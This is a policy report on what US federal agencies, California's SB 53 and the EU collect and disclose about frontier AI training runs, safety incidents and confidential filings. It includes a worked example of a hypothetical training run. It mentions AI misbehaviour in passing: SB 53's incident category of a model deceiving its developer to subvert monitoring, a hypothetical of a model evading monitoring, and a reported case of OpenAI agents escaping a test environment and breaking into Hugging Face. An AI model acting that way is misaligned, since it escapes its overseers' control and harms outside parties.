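BIS does not appear to have published even aggregate results from the AI survey, and it revealed little in the proposed rule. Although it had sent out the survey more than seven months earlier, it said only that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds. To support its statement that the training threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", it cited a public list compiled by the research institute Epoch AI rather than its own data. This suggests that BIS was being careful, perhaps to protect its respondents,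 but it may also have lacked better figures.

### Federal reporting in late 2026

No federal law currently appears to require developers to report their training runs. Some developers voluntarily give the government access to unreleased models. Their main contact is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology.

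According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, the three companies agreed in May 2026 to let the center test models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had worked with the center since 2024, renegotiated their agreements. By then, the center had completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models.

The government learns from these arrangements that a model exists, often before the public does. But a company can offer a model for testing only after it has done most of the training, so officials get much less warning than they would from the notifications that BIS proposed. They also do not necessarily learn how much compute the company used or where the hardware is, and they have no list of planned runs to help them check whether a company has offered every model it should.

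The agreements' secrecy terms do not appear to be public. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in May the Commerce Department removed a website section about its agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without giving a reason. In June the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments of models. The public therefore learned less about the center's work just as more companies began to cooperate with it.

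Exemption 4 and the Trade Secrets Act would protect most of the information that companies give the center voluntarily. Section 705(d) would not cover it, because the government does not obtain it under the Defense Production Act. If a company's agreement with the center is a formal cooperative research and development agreement, a separate statute also forbids the agency from disclosing the company's confidential commercial information. That statute also lets the agency withhold certain results of the joint research, which could include the center's own test results, for up to five years.

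The government has also become more involved in model releases. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* describes an executive order of 2 June 2026 that created a way for developers and the government to cooperate voluntarily on releases. Ten days later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to export its Mythos and Fable models or to give foreign citizens access to them, even inside the United States. The department later exempted certain trusted partners from the requirement for one of the models.

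BIS could learn a good deal about a model from an application for such a licence, though again only after training. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires the Commerce Department to keep licence applications from the public unless the Secretary decides that releasing them is in the national interest. This gives the Secretary more discretion than section 705(d), which allows release only for the sake of national defense. The 2018 Act also expressly preserves Congress's access.

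The voluntary system for reviewing releases was still being developed in late July. Hess (2026) reported in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that the process, the definition of a frontier model, and whether the reviews would really be voluntary all remained unclear.

On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is also voluntary. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers companies' internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. None of these involves reporting training runs to the government. An auditor might learn about planned runs, but FOIA covers federal agencies' records, so the public could not use it to obtain the auditor's files unless an agency also held them.

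Some advocates want the government to know more about how companies build their models. In October, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). At the time, Jay Clayton, Trump's choice to lead a federal AI task force, was shaping the government's relationship with developers.

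As long as section 705 remains in force, the administration could obtain information about training runs without waiting for Congress to adopt such a proposal. BIS still surveys other industries. In November 2026, Newsroom America carried an announcement that BIS and the Department of War would survey about 500 manufacturing entities on the obstacles to using 3D printing in defense production. BIS could send AI developers a questionnaire under the same statute, and their answers would be confidential from submission.

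## What California makes public and what it keeps confidential

California's SB 53 does not require a developer to tell the state that it plans to train a model, is training one or has finished. A company could complete a run of 10^27 operations, ten times the law's compute threshold, without filing any notice. But the law makes large developers publish some documents and send others to the state in confidence. The confidential ones can cover models that nobody outside the company has seen.

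### Who the law covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material changes the developer makes. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model, or has begun to train one and intends to use that much compute. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

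A company's duties can therefore start on the first day of a training run, even though it does not have to report the run. Rivals might still get a hint of the run, because a company that becomes a large frontier developer must publish a safety framework. The hint would be weak, since the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily before the law required them.

The state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and annually after that, whether the Legislature should update these definitions. Among other things, it must consider whether people outside a company could verify that the law covers a model. This would be difficult now, because SB 53 doesn't require companies to state a model's training compute in any of the documents it makes them produce.

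### What developers publish

The safety framework explains how a large frontier developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

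The framework must also cover the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of using models inside the company. The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If the developer makes a material change, it must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days.

Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. A smaller developer's report needs only the company's website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large frontier developer must add summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. It can put all this in a system card, the document many companies already publish about a new model's tests and behaviour.

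A developer must publish a transparency report when it makes a model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A company can therefore give a model to outside testers, or use it in-house for a year, without publishing a report. The report gives the public much more information about risk than an EU notification would, but almost none about the training run. It does not have to include when training took place or what hardware the company used.

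### What developers may redact

A developer may redact these documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. Unlike the EU's AI Act, SB 53 does not separately protect confidential business information. To redact a poor test result, a company would have to show that the result was a trade secret or that publishing it would be dangerous or unlawful; the risk of worrying customers would not be enough.

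In the published version, the developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for the redaction allows. For example, a developer could remove a paragraph about its internal network and write that it withheld details of access controls to protect its cybersecurity. The developer must keep the full text for five years.

Nobody in government has to approve a redaction beforehand, and SB 53 does not expressly entitle OES to see the full text. The Attorney General can sue a large frontier developer that fails to publish a compliant document, for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and could seek the redacted passages as evidence. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have let the Attorney General request unredacted copies, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom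 vetoed that bill in 2024, and SB 53 has no such provision.

There appears to be no public count of the redactions developers have made since the law took effect in January 2026. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists publishing safety protocols, "often in redacted form", as a common feature of the rules and commitments it compares. This shows that redaction is normal in such schemes, but not how much individual companies remove.

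Even an accurate count of redactions would probably understate how much developers withhold. SB 53 requires summaries of risk assessments, so a company can reduce 40 pages of results to two paragraphs without redacting anything or giving a reason. The main limit is a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Redactions are more likely when a company publishes a document it originally wrote for its own staff, in which case they may indicate greater openness.

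### What developers and employees report to the state

Any frontier developer, large or small, must report a critical safety incident to OES within 15 days of discovering it. The report includes the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The Assembly committee understood this as an additional duty, so the developer would still have to report the incident to OES.

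Large frontier developers must also send OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets and gives OES in writing.

These summaries are the closest thing in SB 53 to a training notification, because they can reveal a model before its release. But the developer does not have to state the model's size or when training began, and it has nothing to summarise until it has assessed the risks of using the model. OES might therefore first hear of a model months after the AI Office would have received a notification.

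An earlier version of the bill would have required developers to publish these internal-use assessments. Legislators moved them to the confidential channel as part of a set of changes that answered opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly committee. They kept the reports on released models public. This is small but direct evidence that legislators were more willing to give up publication for models still inside the company than for released ones.

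SB 53 also protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report dangers or violations to the Attorney General, to federal authorities or within the company. The final version does not cover contractors. A covered employee could warn that a model in training posed a specific and substantial danger to the public. Keeping the training run secret would not in itself be a violation to report, because the company has no duty to disclose it.

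Developers submit incident reports and internal-use summaries through the same online portal. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page describes the portal as secure and offers it to members of the public who also want to report incidents confidentially. The page does not give the number of reports.

SB 53 requires smaller frontier developers to report incidents too, but its civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers. A frontier developer with revenue of $400 million therefore faces no fine under the Act if it fails to report an incident.

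### Serious incidents that developers need not report

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk

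Developers therefore do not necessarily have to report the theft of a model's weights. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights and nobody was hurt, the theft would not meet the first definition, and the developer could argue that it did not meet the others. Yet the theft of weights was one of the main dangers BIS wanted to assess through its proposed reports.

The definition mattered in 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state considered the incident below SB 53's reporting threshold. The public knows about it because the companies disclosed it. The state may therefore receive fewer confidential reports than an outsider would expect, and a low number would be poor evidence that little had gone wrong.

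OpenAI asked for a broader law in August. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it wanted developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. SB 53 does not currently require this monitoring. But a company can monitor a training run without telling the state, so the proposal as Engadget reports it falls well short of a training notification. *Trust but Verify* also concludes that California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

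### Who may see the reports

SB 53 exempts incident reports, internal-use reports and employee reports from the California Public Records Act, the state's law on access to government documents. Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code sets different rules for these reports once the government has them.

OES must take "all necessary precautions" to protect reports "related to internal use" and to limit access to personnel with a specific need to know. That wording is broad enough to cover an incident report about a model in internal use, but no such rule expressly covers other incident reports or employee reports. It would be sensible for OES to apply the stricter rule to those too.

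The limit on access matters because the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, which hosts the portal, includes by statute representatives of the state's highway patrol, the University of California and the FBI, among others. A need-to-know rule should prevent these representatives from browsing developers' risk assessments, provided that OES enforces it.

The Attorney General and OES may pass incident reports and employee reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. They must first strongly consider any risks to trade secrets, public safety, national security or the developer's cybersecurity. They do not have to consult the developer or obtain a promise of secrecy from the recipient.

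This power does not cover internal-use summaries. If a summary revealed that an unreleased model had begun to evade its developer's monitoring, OES could not use this power to share the summary with the federal government. It might argue that federal officials responding to the danger were "personnel" with a need to know, because the law does not limit that word to OES's own staff. This argument would probably be good enough in an emergency. It is much weaker for routine sharing, because legislators listed the reports that OES may pass on and left these summaries out.

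The list of recipients also does not include foreign governments. If the European Commission asked for an incident report about a model sold in both the EU and California, OES would have no express authority to provide it. The same is probably true of a request from New York, because California's statutes normally use "state agency" to mean a California agency.

### Whether OES could release a report anyway

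An exemption from the Public Records Act does not normally forbid disclosure. In *Marken v. Santa Monica-Malibu Unified School District* (2012), a teacher tried to stop a school district from releasing records of a harassment investigation. The California Court of Appeal explained that someone who objects to a release must find another law that makes the information confidential.

On this view, OES could publish an incident report, but it would still have to respect trade secrets, and disclosing them could cost the state money. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that a government may owe compensation if it discloses trade secrets that a company submitted under an explicit guarantee of confidentiality. A developer could argue that the portal's invitation to submit reports confidentially is such a guarantee, although a statement on a website is weaker than one in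 a statute.

SB 53 can reasonably be read as going further and prohibiting publication. It names the bodies that may receive incident reports, and the public is not among them. It also forbids OES to include in its annual report trade secrets or information that would compromise security. These limits on a summary would make little sense if OES could publish the original documents.

OES probably has some discretion to release incident reports but very little to release internal-use summaries. For incident reports, the Legislature chose an exemption rather than a ban on disclosure. The limits on the annual report show that some details must stay secret, but OES could still release the rest. For internal-use summaries, however, OES must restrict access to people with a need to know. That duty is very hard to reconcile with publication, so it works as a ban even though the law does not use the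 word. No court seems to have considered either point.

A ban of this kind is milder than the Defense Production Act's because SB 53 sets no criminal penalty for an official who breaks it. Other state laws might apply, depending on how the official obtained or used the information.

Under the Public Records Act, an agency that discloses an exempt record to one member of the public generally gives up its right to withhold it from others, so OES could not easily favour one journalist over another. An agency does not lose that right by sharing the record with another government agency that agrees to keep it confidential.

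The Legislature's stated reasons for secrecy are also narrower than the exemption. California's constitution requires findings to justify any law that limits public access to official documents, and requires courts to read such limits narrowly. The Legislature found that the reports might contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident, but did not mention commercial harm. Someone requesting an old report that was no longer dangerous could cite these findings to urge OES to release it, but probably could not force OES to do so, because the exemption covers whole reports and has no expiry date.

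### What an outsider could still request

The exemption covers only three kinds of report. A large frontier developer that chooses to report every six months instead of every three must tell OES in writing, and that letter is not itself a report of a risk assessment. A journalist could request these letters to find out which companies consider themselves large frontier developers, and could also request any record of the number or dates of the reports OES has received.

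OES might refuse to release a record under a general provision of the Public Records Act that lets an agency withhold it if the public interest in secrecy clearly outweighs the public interest in disclosure. The argument for secrecy would be strongest if there were only one filer and the date matched an unannounced problem. It would be weaker for a simple list of companies that everyone already assumes the law covers.

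SB 53 exempts incident reports "submitted to the Office of Emergency Services" (OES), but a developer may send its 24-hour warning to a police force or another authority. That copy would need protection under another rule, such as the Public Records Act's exemption for law enforcement investigations. A warning sent to the FBI, or an incident report that OES forwarded to a federal agency, would be a federal record. California's exemption does not bind federal agencies. They would have to decide a request for the record under the Freedom of Information Act, and could usually protect commercial information under its fourth exemption.

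### The annual report

From 1 January 2027, OES must send the Legislature and the Governor a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated" information about critical safety incidents. The report must not include anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or national security. SB 53 does not expressly require OES to publish the report, but the Assembly committee expected it to. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in a public list of agency reports, also has a space for a web address.

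The report will cover only incidents that OES has reviewed since the previous edition. OES must review developers' reports but may ignore those from the public, and it has no deadline for finishing a review. An incident from November 2026 could therefore first appear in the edition due in January 2028. The Attorney General must produce a similar report about employees' warnings. Neither report has to cover internal-use summaries, so the public may never even learn how many the state receives.

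When few companies report, a published total can help each one estimate its rivals' figures. Suppose three developers report five, two and one incidents, and OES publishes the total of eight. The first developer can subtract its own five and learn that its two rivals reported three between them. The second can subtract its own two and learn that the other two reported six. If it also knows that each of them reported at least one, it can infer that neither reported more than five, which is the number the first developer reported.

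If only two companies had reported, each could work out the other's figure exactly by subtracting its own from the total. Outsiders could likewise subtract any incident that a company had both reported and publicly admitted.

One test that statistical agencies use for this problem, the p-percent rule, measures how closely the second-largest contributor to a total could estimate the largest contributor's figure by subtracting its own figure from the total. In the example, the second developer, knowing nothing else, gets an upper estimate of six. The true figure is five, so the estimate is 20% too high. An agency would publish the total if it required every estimate to be wrong by at least 10%, but not if it required at least 25%.

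A total of zero would reveal the most, because everyone would know that OES had reviewed no incident from any company. The first edition could realistically report zero if even the Hugging Face break-in did not qualify.

OES could publish a range, such as "fewer than ten", or combine figures from several years. It could also leave out the number and describe the causes of incidents and the safeguards that failed. This would be more useful to other developers, but a vivid description can identify a company without naming it. For example, most readers could identify the company in an anonymous account of agents breaking into a well-known host of AI models. SB 53 does not define "anonymous" or set a minimum number of companies that a published total must cover, so OES will have to choose its own rule.

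Revealing a company's incident count would usually do modest harm, since a rival would learn that the company had an incident but not how its model works. The larger risk is that a company unsure whether an event meets the definition won't report it if it expects others to work out its count.

### Reporting to a federal agency instead

SB 53 lets a developer meet its incident-reporting duties by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that OES has designated. The federal standards must be at least substantially equivalent to California's, and the document must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. The federal document does not have to require any report to California. The developer declares to OES that it intends to use this route, and it violates SB 53 if it then fails to meet the federal standard.

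If a developer reported an incident only to a federal agency, OES would have nothing to review or include in its annual report. A federal disclosure rule would govern the incident report, and California officials would see it only if the federal agency shared it. If the developer with five incidents in the example did this, California's total would fall from eight to three, and readers might mistake the drop for an improvement in safety.

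A developer that uses a federal rule for incidents would apparently still have to send OES its summaries of risk from internal use. Following the federal rule counts as compliance only with section 22757.13, and the duty to send the summaries comes from section 22757.12. No federal rule of the required kind appears to exist yet, so this option has had no practical effect.

SB 53 does not apply to the extent that it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If a defense contract prohibited a company from disclosing an incident involving a military version of its model, the company could argue that it did not have to report the incident to California.

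### Federal efforts to override state laws

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, three weeks before SB 53 took effect. The order directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules.

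An executive order cannot itself cancel a state law, which would take an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, called it "outrageous" for the federal government to take no action on AI while telling states not to act either, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). He suggested that his law would make a good national standard.

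The executive order singled out state laws that may violate the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, by compelling AI companies to disclose information. A developer could cite *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), in which a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they dealt with hate speech and misinformation. California could reply that a summary of safety tests is factual and does not force a company to take a position on a political controversy. The confidential reports would probably be easiest for California to defend, because they resemble ordinary filings to a regulator. A successful First Amendment challenge might therefore strike down the requirement to publish documents but leave confidential reporting in place.

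No court appears to have blocked SB 53. KPMG (2026) warned in August that federal action could still displace some state AI laws, and said it was unclear whether the option to follow a federal rule would reduce that risk. Members of Congress have also kept introducing bills to override state AI laws, though Steptoe thought at one point that the bills were unlikely to pass.

If Congress overrode the duty to report, OES would still hold the reports it had already received. The exemption from the Public Records Act would probably continue to protect them, because it governs California's own files and SB 53 provides that the rest of the law survives if part of it becomes invalid. A federal law could displace the exemption only if it also dealt with those files.

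### Changes in 2026 and the laws of other states

California's Legislature does not appear to have amended SB 53 in the session that ended on 31 August 2026. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*, a non-exhaustive review of the most notable new laws, mentions no such amendment.

Two of the laws Newsom signed in September could still affect what outsiders learn. SB 813 directs the state to develop a framework for independent organisations that check whether AI systems and models comply with applicable laws and standards. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors, who must keep audit records for at least ten years and meet independence standards from 2029. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* describes the aim as ensuring that companies are not the only judges of their own technology. An auditor might see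 redacted text in full, but the public could not use the Public Records Act to obtain a private auditor's own files.

New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents than California does, 72 hours according to CSIS. Illinois enacted a law in mid-2026 that KPMG describes as based on California's and New York's. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups all three as laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

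## One training run followed through the three sets of rules

Suppose a large American developer that sells its models in the EU plans a training run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP. The developer will use 120,000 chips, each with a theoretical maximum speed of 10^15 operations per second, and expects them to average 40% of that speed. It starts training on 1 March 2027 and releases the model in the United States and the EU on 1 August.

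The company and the run are invented, but the chip is realistic. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) use a speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second for Nvidia's H100. The invented company's revenue exceeds $500 million, which makes it a large frontier developer in California. It has also signed the EU's Code of Practice, as the Commission says most of the relevant providers have. The example assumes that the EU and California keep their rules of late 2026, and that BIS finalised its 2024 proposal unchanged.

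The EU's threshold may well change, since the European Commission describes it as under review. But the run's compute is 30 times the present threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so the run would still be covered if the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26 FLOP.

### How long the run takes

The cluster's theoretical maximum speed is the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each:

120,000 × 10^15 = 1.2 × 10^20 operations per second

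This is above the US proposal's cluster threshold of 10^20, so whoever acquired the cluster would have had to report it. The margin is small, though. Some chips can skip certain multiplications by zero, a feature called sparsity, and manufacturers may advertise the resulting speed, which can be twice as high. BIS's proposal in the Federal Register excluded sparsity, so if the 10^15 figure included it, the cluster would fall below the threshold. The company would still have had to report the run.

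At 40% utilization, the effective speed is:

1.2 × 10^20 × 0.4 = 4.8 × 10^19 operations per second

The run therefore takes:

3 × 10^26 ÷ 4.8 × 10^19 = 6.25 million seconds, or about 72 days

The run's cumulative compute passes 10^25 operations after 2.4 days, on 3 March, and 10^26 after 24.1 days, on 25 March. Training ends on 12 May. If the chips averaged 30% of their maximum speed, the run would take 96 days; at 50% it would take 58. The total compute and the company's legal duties would be the same in each case.

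### The filings in order

| Date in 2027 | What happens | What the company files |
|---|---|---|
| 15 January | The company has decided on the run | US notice (proposal only) |
| 1 February | It commits the chips | Nothing yet; the EU's two weeks begin |
| 15 February | Preparations continue | Last day for the EU notification |
| 1 March | Training starts | Nothing |
| 3 March | The total passes 10^25 FLOP | Nothing |
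| 25 March | The total passes 10^26 FLOP | Nothing |
| 15 April | The run is about 62% complete | Second US notice (proposal only) |
| 12 May | Training ends | Nothing |
| May to July | The company tests the model and uses it internally | California: confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use |
| 1 August | The company releases the model | California: public transparency report. EU: public summary of training content and confidential model report |

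The company files nothing when it crosses either compute threshold. If it waited until 3 March to start counting the EU's two-week notification period, it would notify the Commission on 17 March, a month late.

The US date depends on when the company made its plans. The notice due on 15 October 2026 would have covered activities planned up to 15 April 2027. A company that had planned the run by October would have had to report it in that notice, three months before the date in the table.

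The EU date is also open to argument. If the company's plans were firm enough to report to BIS on 15 January, the Commission could say that the company already knew it would cross the threshold, so the EU deadline was 29 January. The company could reply that it had not yet secured the chips and that such plans often change. The guidelines link a provider's knowledge to the allocation of computing resources, which supports 1 February. This defence would be weak if the company had agreed everything with its supplier and only had to sign the contract.

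The US scheme would have given the earliest warning, but BIS would have had to wait for test results. If BIS had sent its questions on 22 January, the answers would have been due on 21 February, before there was a model to test. The second notice would have led to another round of questions. If BIS had sent those on 22 April, the answers would have been due on 22 May, ten days after training ended, when the company might have had some early results.

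California receives no notice of the training itself. If the company uses the model internally in May and sends its quarterly summary at the end of June, OES may first hear of the model more than four months after the AI Office does. Without internal use, OES may not hear of it until the public does, on 1 August.

### What each government collects and publishes

The table shows how each regime would treat eight pieces of information. A question mark means the law is unclear or the answer depends on what officials decide to ask. BIS never adopted its proposal, so the US column shows what would have happened under it.

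| Information | EU AI Act | US proposal | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Held in confidence; published at release | Held in confidence | Published |
| Model name | Held in confidence; published at release | Held in confidence (?) | Published at release |
| Training compute | Held in confidence | Held in confidence | Not collected |
| Training dates | Held in confidence (?) | Held in confidence | Not collected |
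| Cluster location | Not collected (?) | Held in confidence (?) | Not collected |
| Weight security | Held in confidence; summary published (?) | Held in confidence | Published, with redactions |
| Test results | Held in confidence; summary published (?) | Held in confidence | Summary published at release; internal-use risks held in confidence |
| Incidents | Held in confidence | Not collected (?) | Held in confidence; published in aggregate |

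In the EU, the names of the developer and the model should become public at release even if the Commission never publishes its list, because the company must publish a summary of the training content. But companies do not always publish one. AIAL, a research group in Dublin, found a summary for OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Luna but none for GPT 5.6 Sol, and was not sure why (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*). If Sol was built on Luna, OpenAI might not need a second summary, so an outsider can't reliably count models by counting summaries.

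The EU notification does not have to include training dates, but an estimate based on the hardware would reveal that the run takes 72 days. The company could instead use the formula based on the model's design. For example, training a model with 2 trillion parameters on 25 trillion tokens also takes 3 × 10^26 FLOP (6 × 2 × 10^12 × 25 × 10^12). The AI Office would then know the size of the model and its training data, but not how long the run would take.

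The AI Office could also request the energy figure in the company's technical documentation, which officials could use to roughly check the compute estimate. They could ask for the cluster's location too if they needed it.

The EU entries for security and test results come mainly from the Code of Practice, under which the company sends the AI Office full documents but publishes only summaries. Article 78 protects both the full documents and incident reports.

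In the United States, the executive order required companies to report the location of large clusters, but BIS left location out of the topics in its draft regulation. BIS could still have asked for it, because the list was not exhaustive. The listed topics also did not expressly include the model's name or incidents. The proposal did not require BIS to publish totals.

The three sets of rules would treat a theft of the model's weights differently. Suppose someone copies the weights on 20 June, the company discovers this the same day, and nobody is hurt. The Code of Practice gives signatories five days to send an initial report of a serious cybersecurity breach like this, so the AI Office should know by 25 June. The Commission has provided a template for serious incident reports since November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for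 serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. BIS would have learned of the theft only if it had asked a question that covered it. The company would probably not have to tell OES, since nobody was hurt.

### What outsiders can estimate

Some companies publish enough for anyone to calculate a model's training compute. Meta said it trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The design formula gives 6 × 4.05 × 10^11 × 1.56 × 10^13, or 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches the total that Meta reported. Digital Magazin's *Neu* attributes the same figure to Austria's regulator, RTR, and adds that figures for closed models such as GPT-4 are estimates because their developers have not published them.

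Epoch AI, the research institute whose list BIS cited in 2024, makes many of these estimates. It works from reports about the hardware, the length of the run, the cost and the model's performance. In 2025 it estimated that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. It also argued that OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the earlier GPT-4.5, and was more confident in that comparison than in a total for GPT-5.

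Epoch grades its estimates by confidence. Its most confident estimates should be accurate to within about a factor of three, the next grade to within a factor of ten, and the most speculative to within about thirty. Suppose it estimated the invented run at 3 × 10^26 FLOP. With an error factor of three, the true figure could be anywhere from 10^26 to 9 × 10^26, so the run would probably have passed both the EU and US thresholds. With a factor of ten, the range would start at 3 × 10^25, which is above the EU threshold but well below the US one. With a factor of thirty, it would be uncertain whether the run had passed even the EU threshold.

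The company's own figure in its EU notification is much more precise, but it is also an estimate. The Commission allows a 30% error, so the true total could be between 2.1 × 10^26 and 3.9 × 10^26.

Outsiders can also look for the hardware. At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including servers and cooling, the cluster in the example would draw nearly 170 megawatts. Its electrical and cooling equipment would be large enough to see in satellite images, and it would often need building or environmental permits that anyone can read. Epoch uses such images and permits to track large data centres.

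In 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, photographed 35 gas turbines from the air at xAI's site in Memphis. The company had applied for a permit for 15. The city's mayor said only 15 were running, but thermal images showed heat coming from 33. The images were good evidence of how much power the site was generating, but they did not show whether xAI was using it to train a model, serve customers or both.

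The errors multiply when an analyst estimates a training run's compute from the building that houses the chips. Suppose the analyst concludes from the cooling equipment that the invented cluster has between 90,000 and 150,000 chips, and guesses that they average 30% to 50% of their maximum speed for 60 to 100 days. The lowest values give 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP and the highest give 6.5 × 10^26. Each range is fairly narrow, but the highest total is more than four times the lowest. The real uncertainty is greater, because the company might train several models on the cluster or use chips elsewhere.

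### When combining sources defeats secrecy

Documents that omit training compute can still help an outsider estimate it. California requires transparency reports only for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. If a company says it is publishing a report because SB 53 requires one, it reveals that the model's training compute exceeded this threshold, even though the state never asked for a figure. An outsider can't draw this inference if the company publishes such reports for all its models, as some do voluntarily.

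An outsider could then estimate an upper limit. Suppose the company has announced its 120,000 chips, and satellite images suggest that they were not running before 1 March, 153 days before release. At 40% utilization, the cluster could perform at most about 6.3 × 10^26 operations in that time. If the company did all the training on this cluster, the outsider now has a range of 10^26 to 6.3 × 10^26 operations without seeing any confidential filing.

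Officials who redact a notification have to account for these calculations. Suppose the Commission releases the total compute after launch but redacts the length of the run. A rival can take the number of chips from the company's announcement and their speed from the manufacturer, assume 40% utilization, and work out that training took 72 days. That is about 208 million chip-hours, which would cost roughly $420 million at an assumed $2 per chip-hour. If the company had kept its costs private, it might reasonably object to releasing the compute total.

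Aggregate figures can also reveal a company's identity. If BIS had announced that one company planned a run above 10^26 operations before July, and only one company was known to be finishing a large enough cluster, outsiders could have guessed its name. The same announcement would have revealed much less if six companies had suitable clusters. Before publishing a total, officials therefore need to consider how many companies outsiders would see as possible filers, as well as how many filed.

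Outsiders could combine public sources to learn much of the secret information about the invented run's developer, the cluster's location and, after release, the rough amount of compute. They would learn much less about how the company protects the weights or which safety tests the model failed, because these leave nothing outsiders can photograph or use in a calculation. They would also struggle to discover a run that the company planned but cancelled.

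Outsiders might see the data centre a year before training begins, but in February they would struggle to tell that the company had assigned it to one model, or how large that model would be. Much of the evidence for a compute estimate appears only at release, more than five months after the AI Office would have received the company's figure. Confidentiality can therefore still protect a launch plan, even if outsiders later estimate the figure closely.

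### Why an estimate is not an official confirmation

An outside estimate may not cover the same compute as the figure in the EU notification. Suppose the company used another 4 × 10^25 FLOP to generate private synthetic data on different chips. Under the Commission's rules, it would have to report a total of 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP. An analyst who watched only the main cluster could correctly estimate that it used 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and that estimate would still differ from the notified figure.

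An estimate also cannot show what the company knew on 1 February, which determines whether it notified the Commission on time. But if Epoch estimated that a model was trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and the AI Office had no notification for it, officials would have good reason to question the developer. To prove a breach, they would then need the company's own records or evidence at least as good.

In the United States, the government would not have to confirm an accurate estimate. In *Fitzgibbon v. CIA* (1990), the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that an earlier disclosure requires an agency to release information only if that disclosure was official, matches the information requested and is equally specific. A journalist's calculation from satellite images is not an official disclosure, so BIS could have kept withholding the company's figure even if the journalist had got it exactly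 right.

An official figure is not always more accurate than an outside estimate, however. The company in the example makes its EU estimate before training begins, and the AI Office may never check it. If the company later extended the run to 5 × 10^26 FLOP, it is unclear whether the rules would require a new notification, since the company had already reported that the model would cross the threshold. An analyst who studied the finished model could then have a more accurate figure than the one in the Commission's files.

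## What states would be likely to publish under an international agreement

If the United States, China and the EU agreed to limit large training runs and register the ones they allowed, each government could tell the others about a run without telling the public. Domestic law treats these two kinds of disclosure differently, so a forecast of one is little help in predicting the other.

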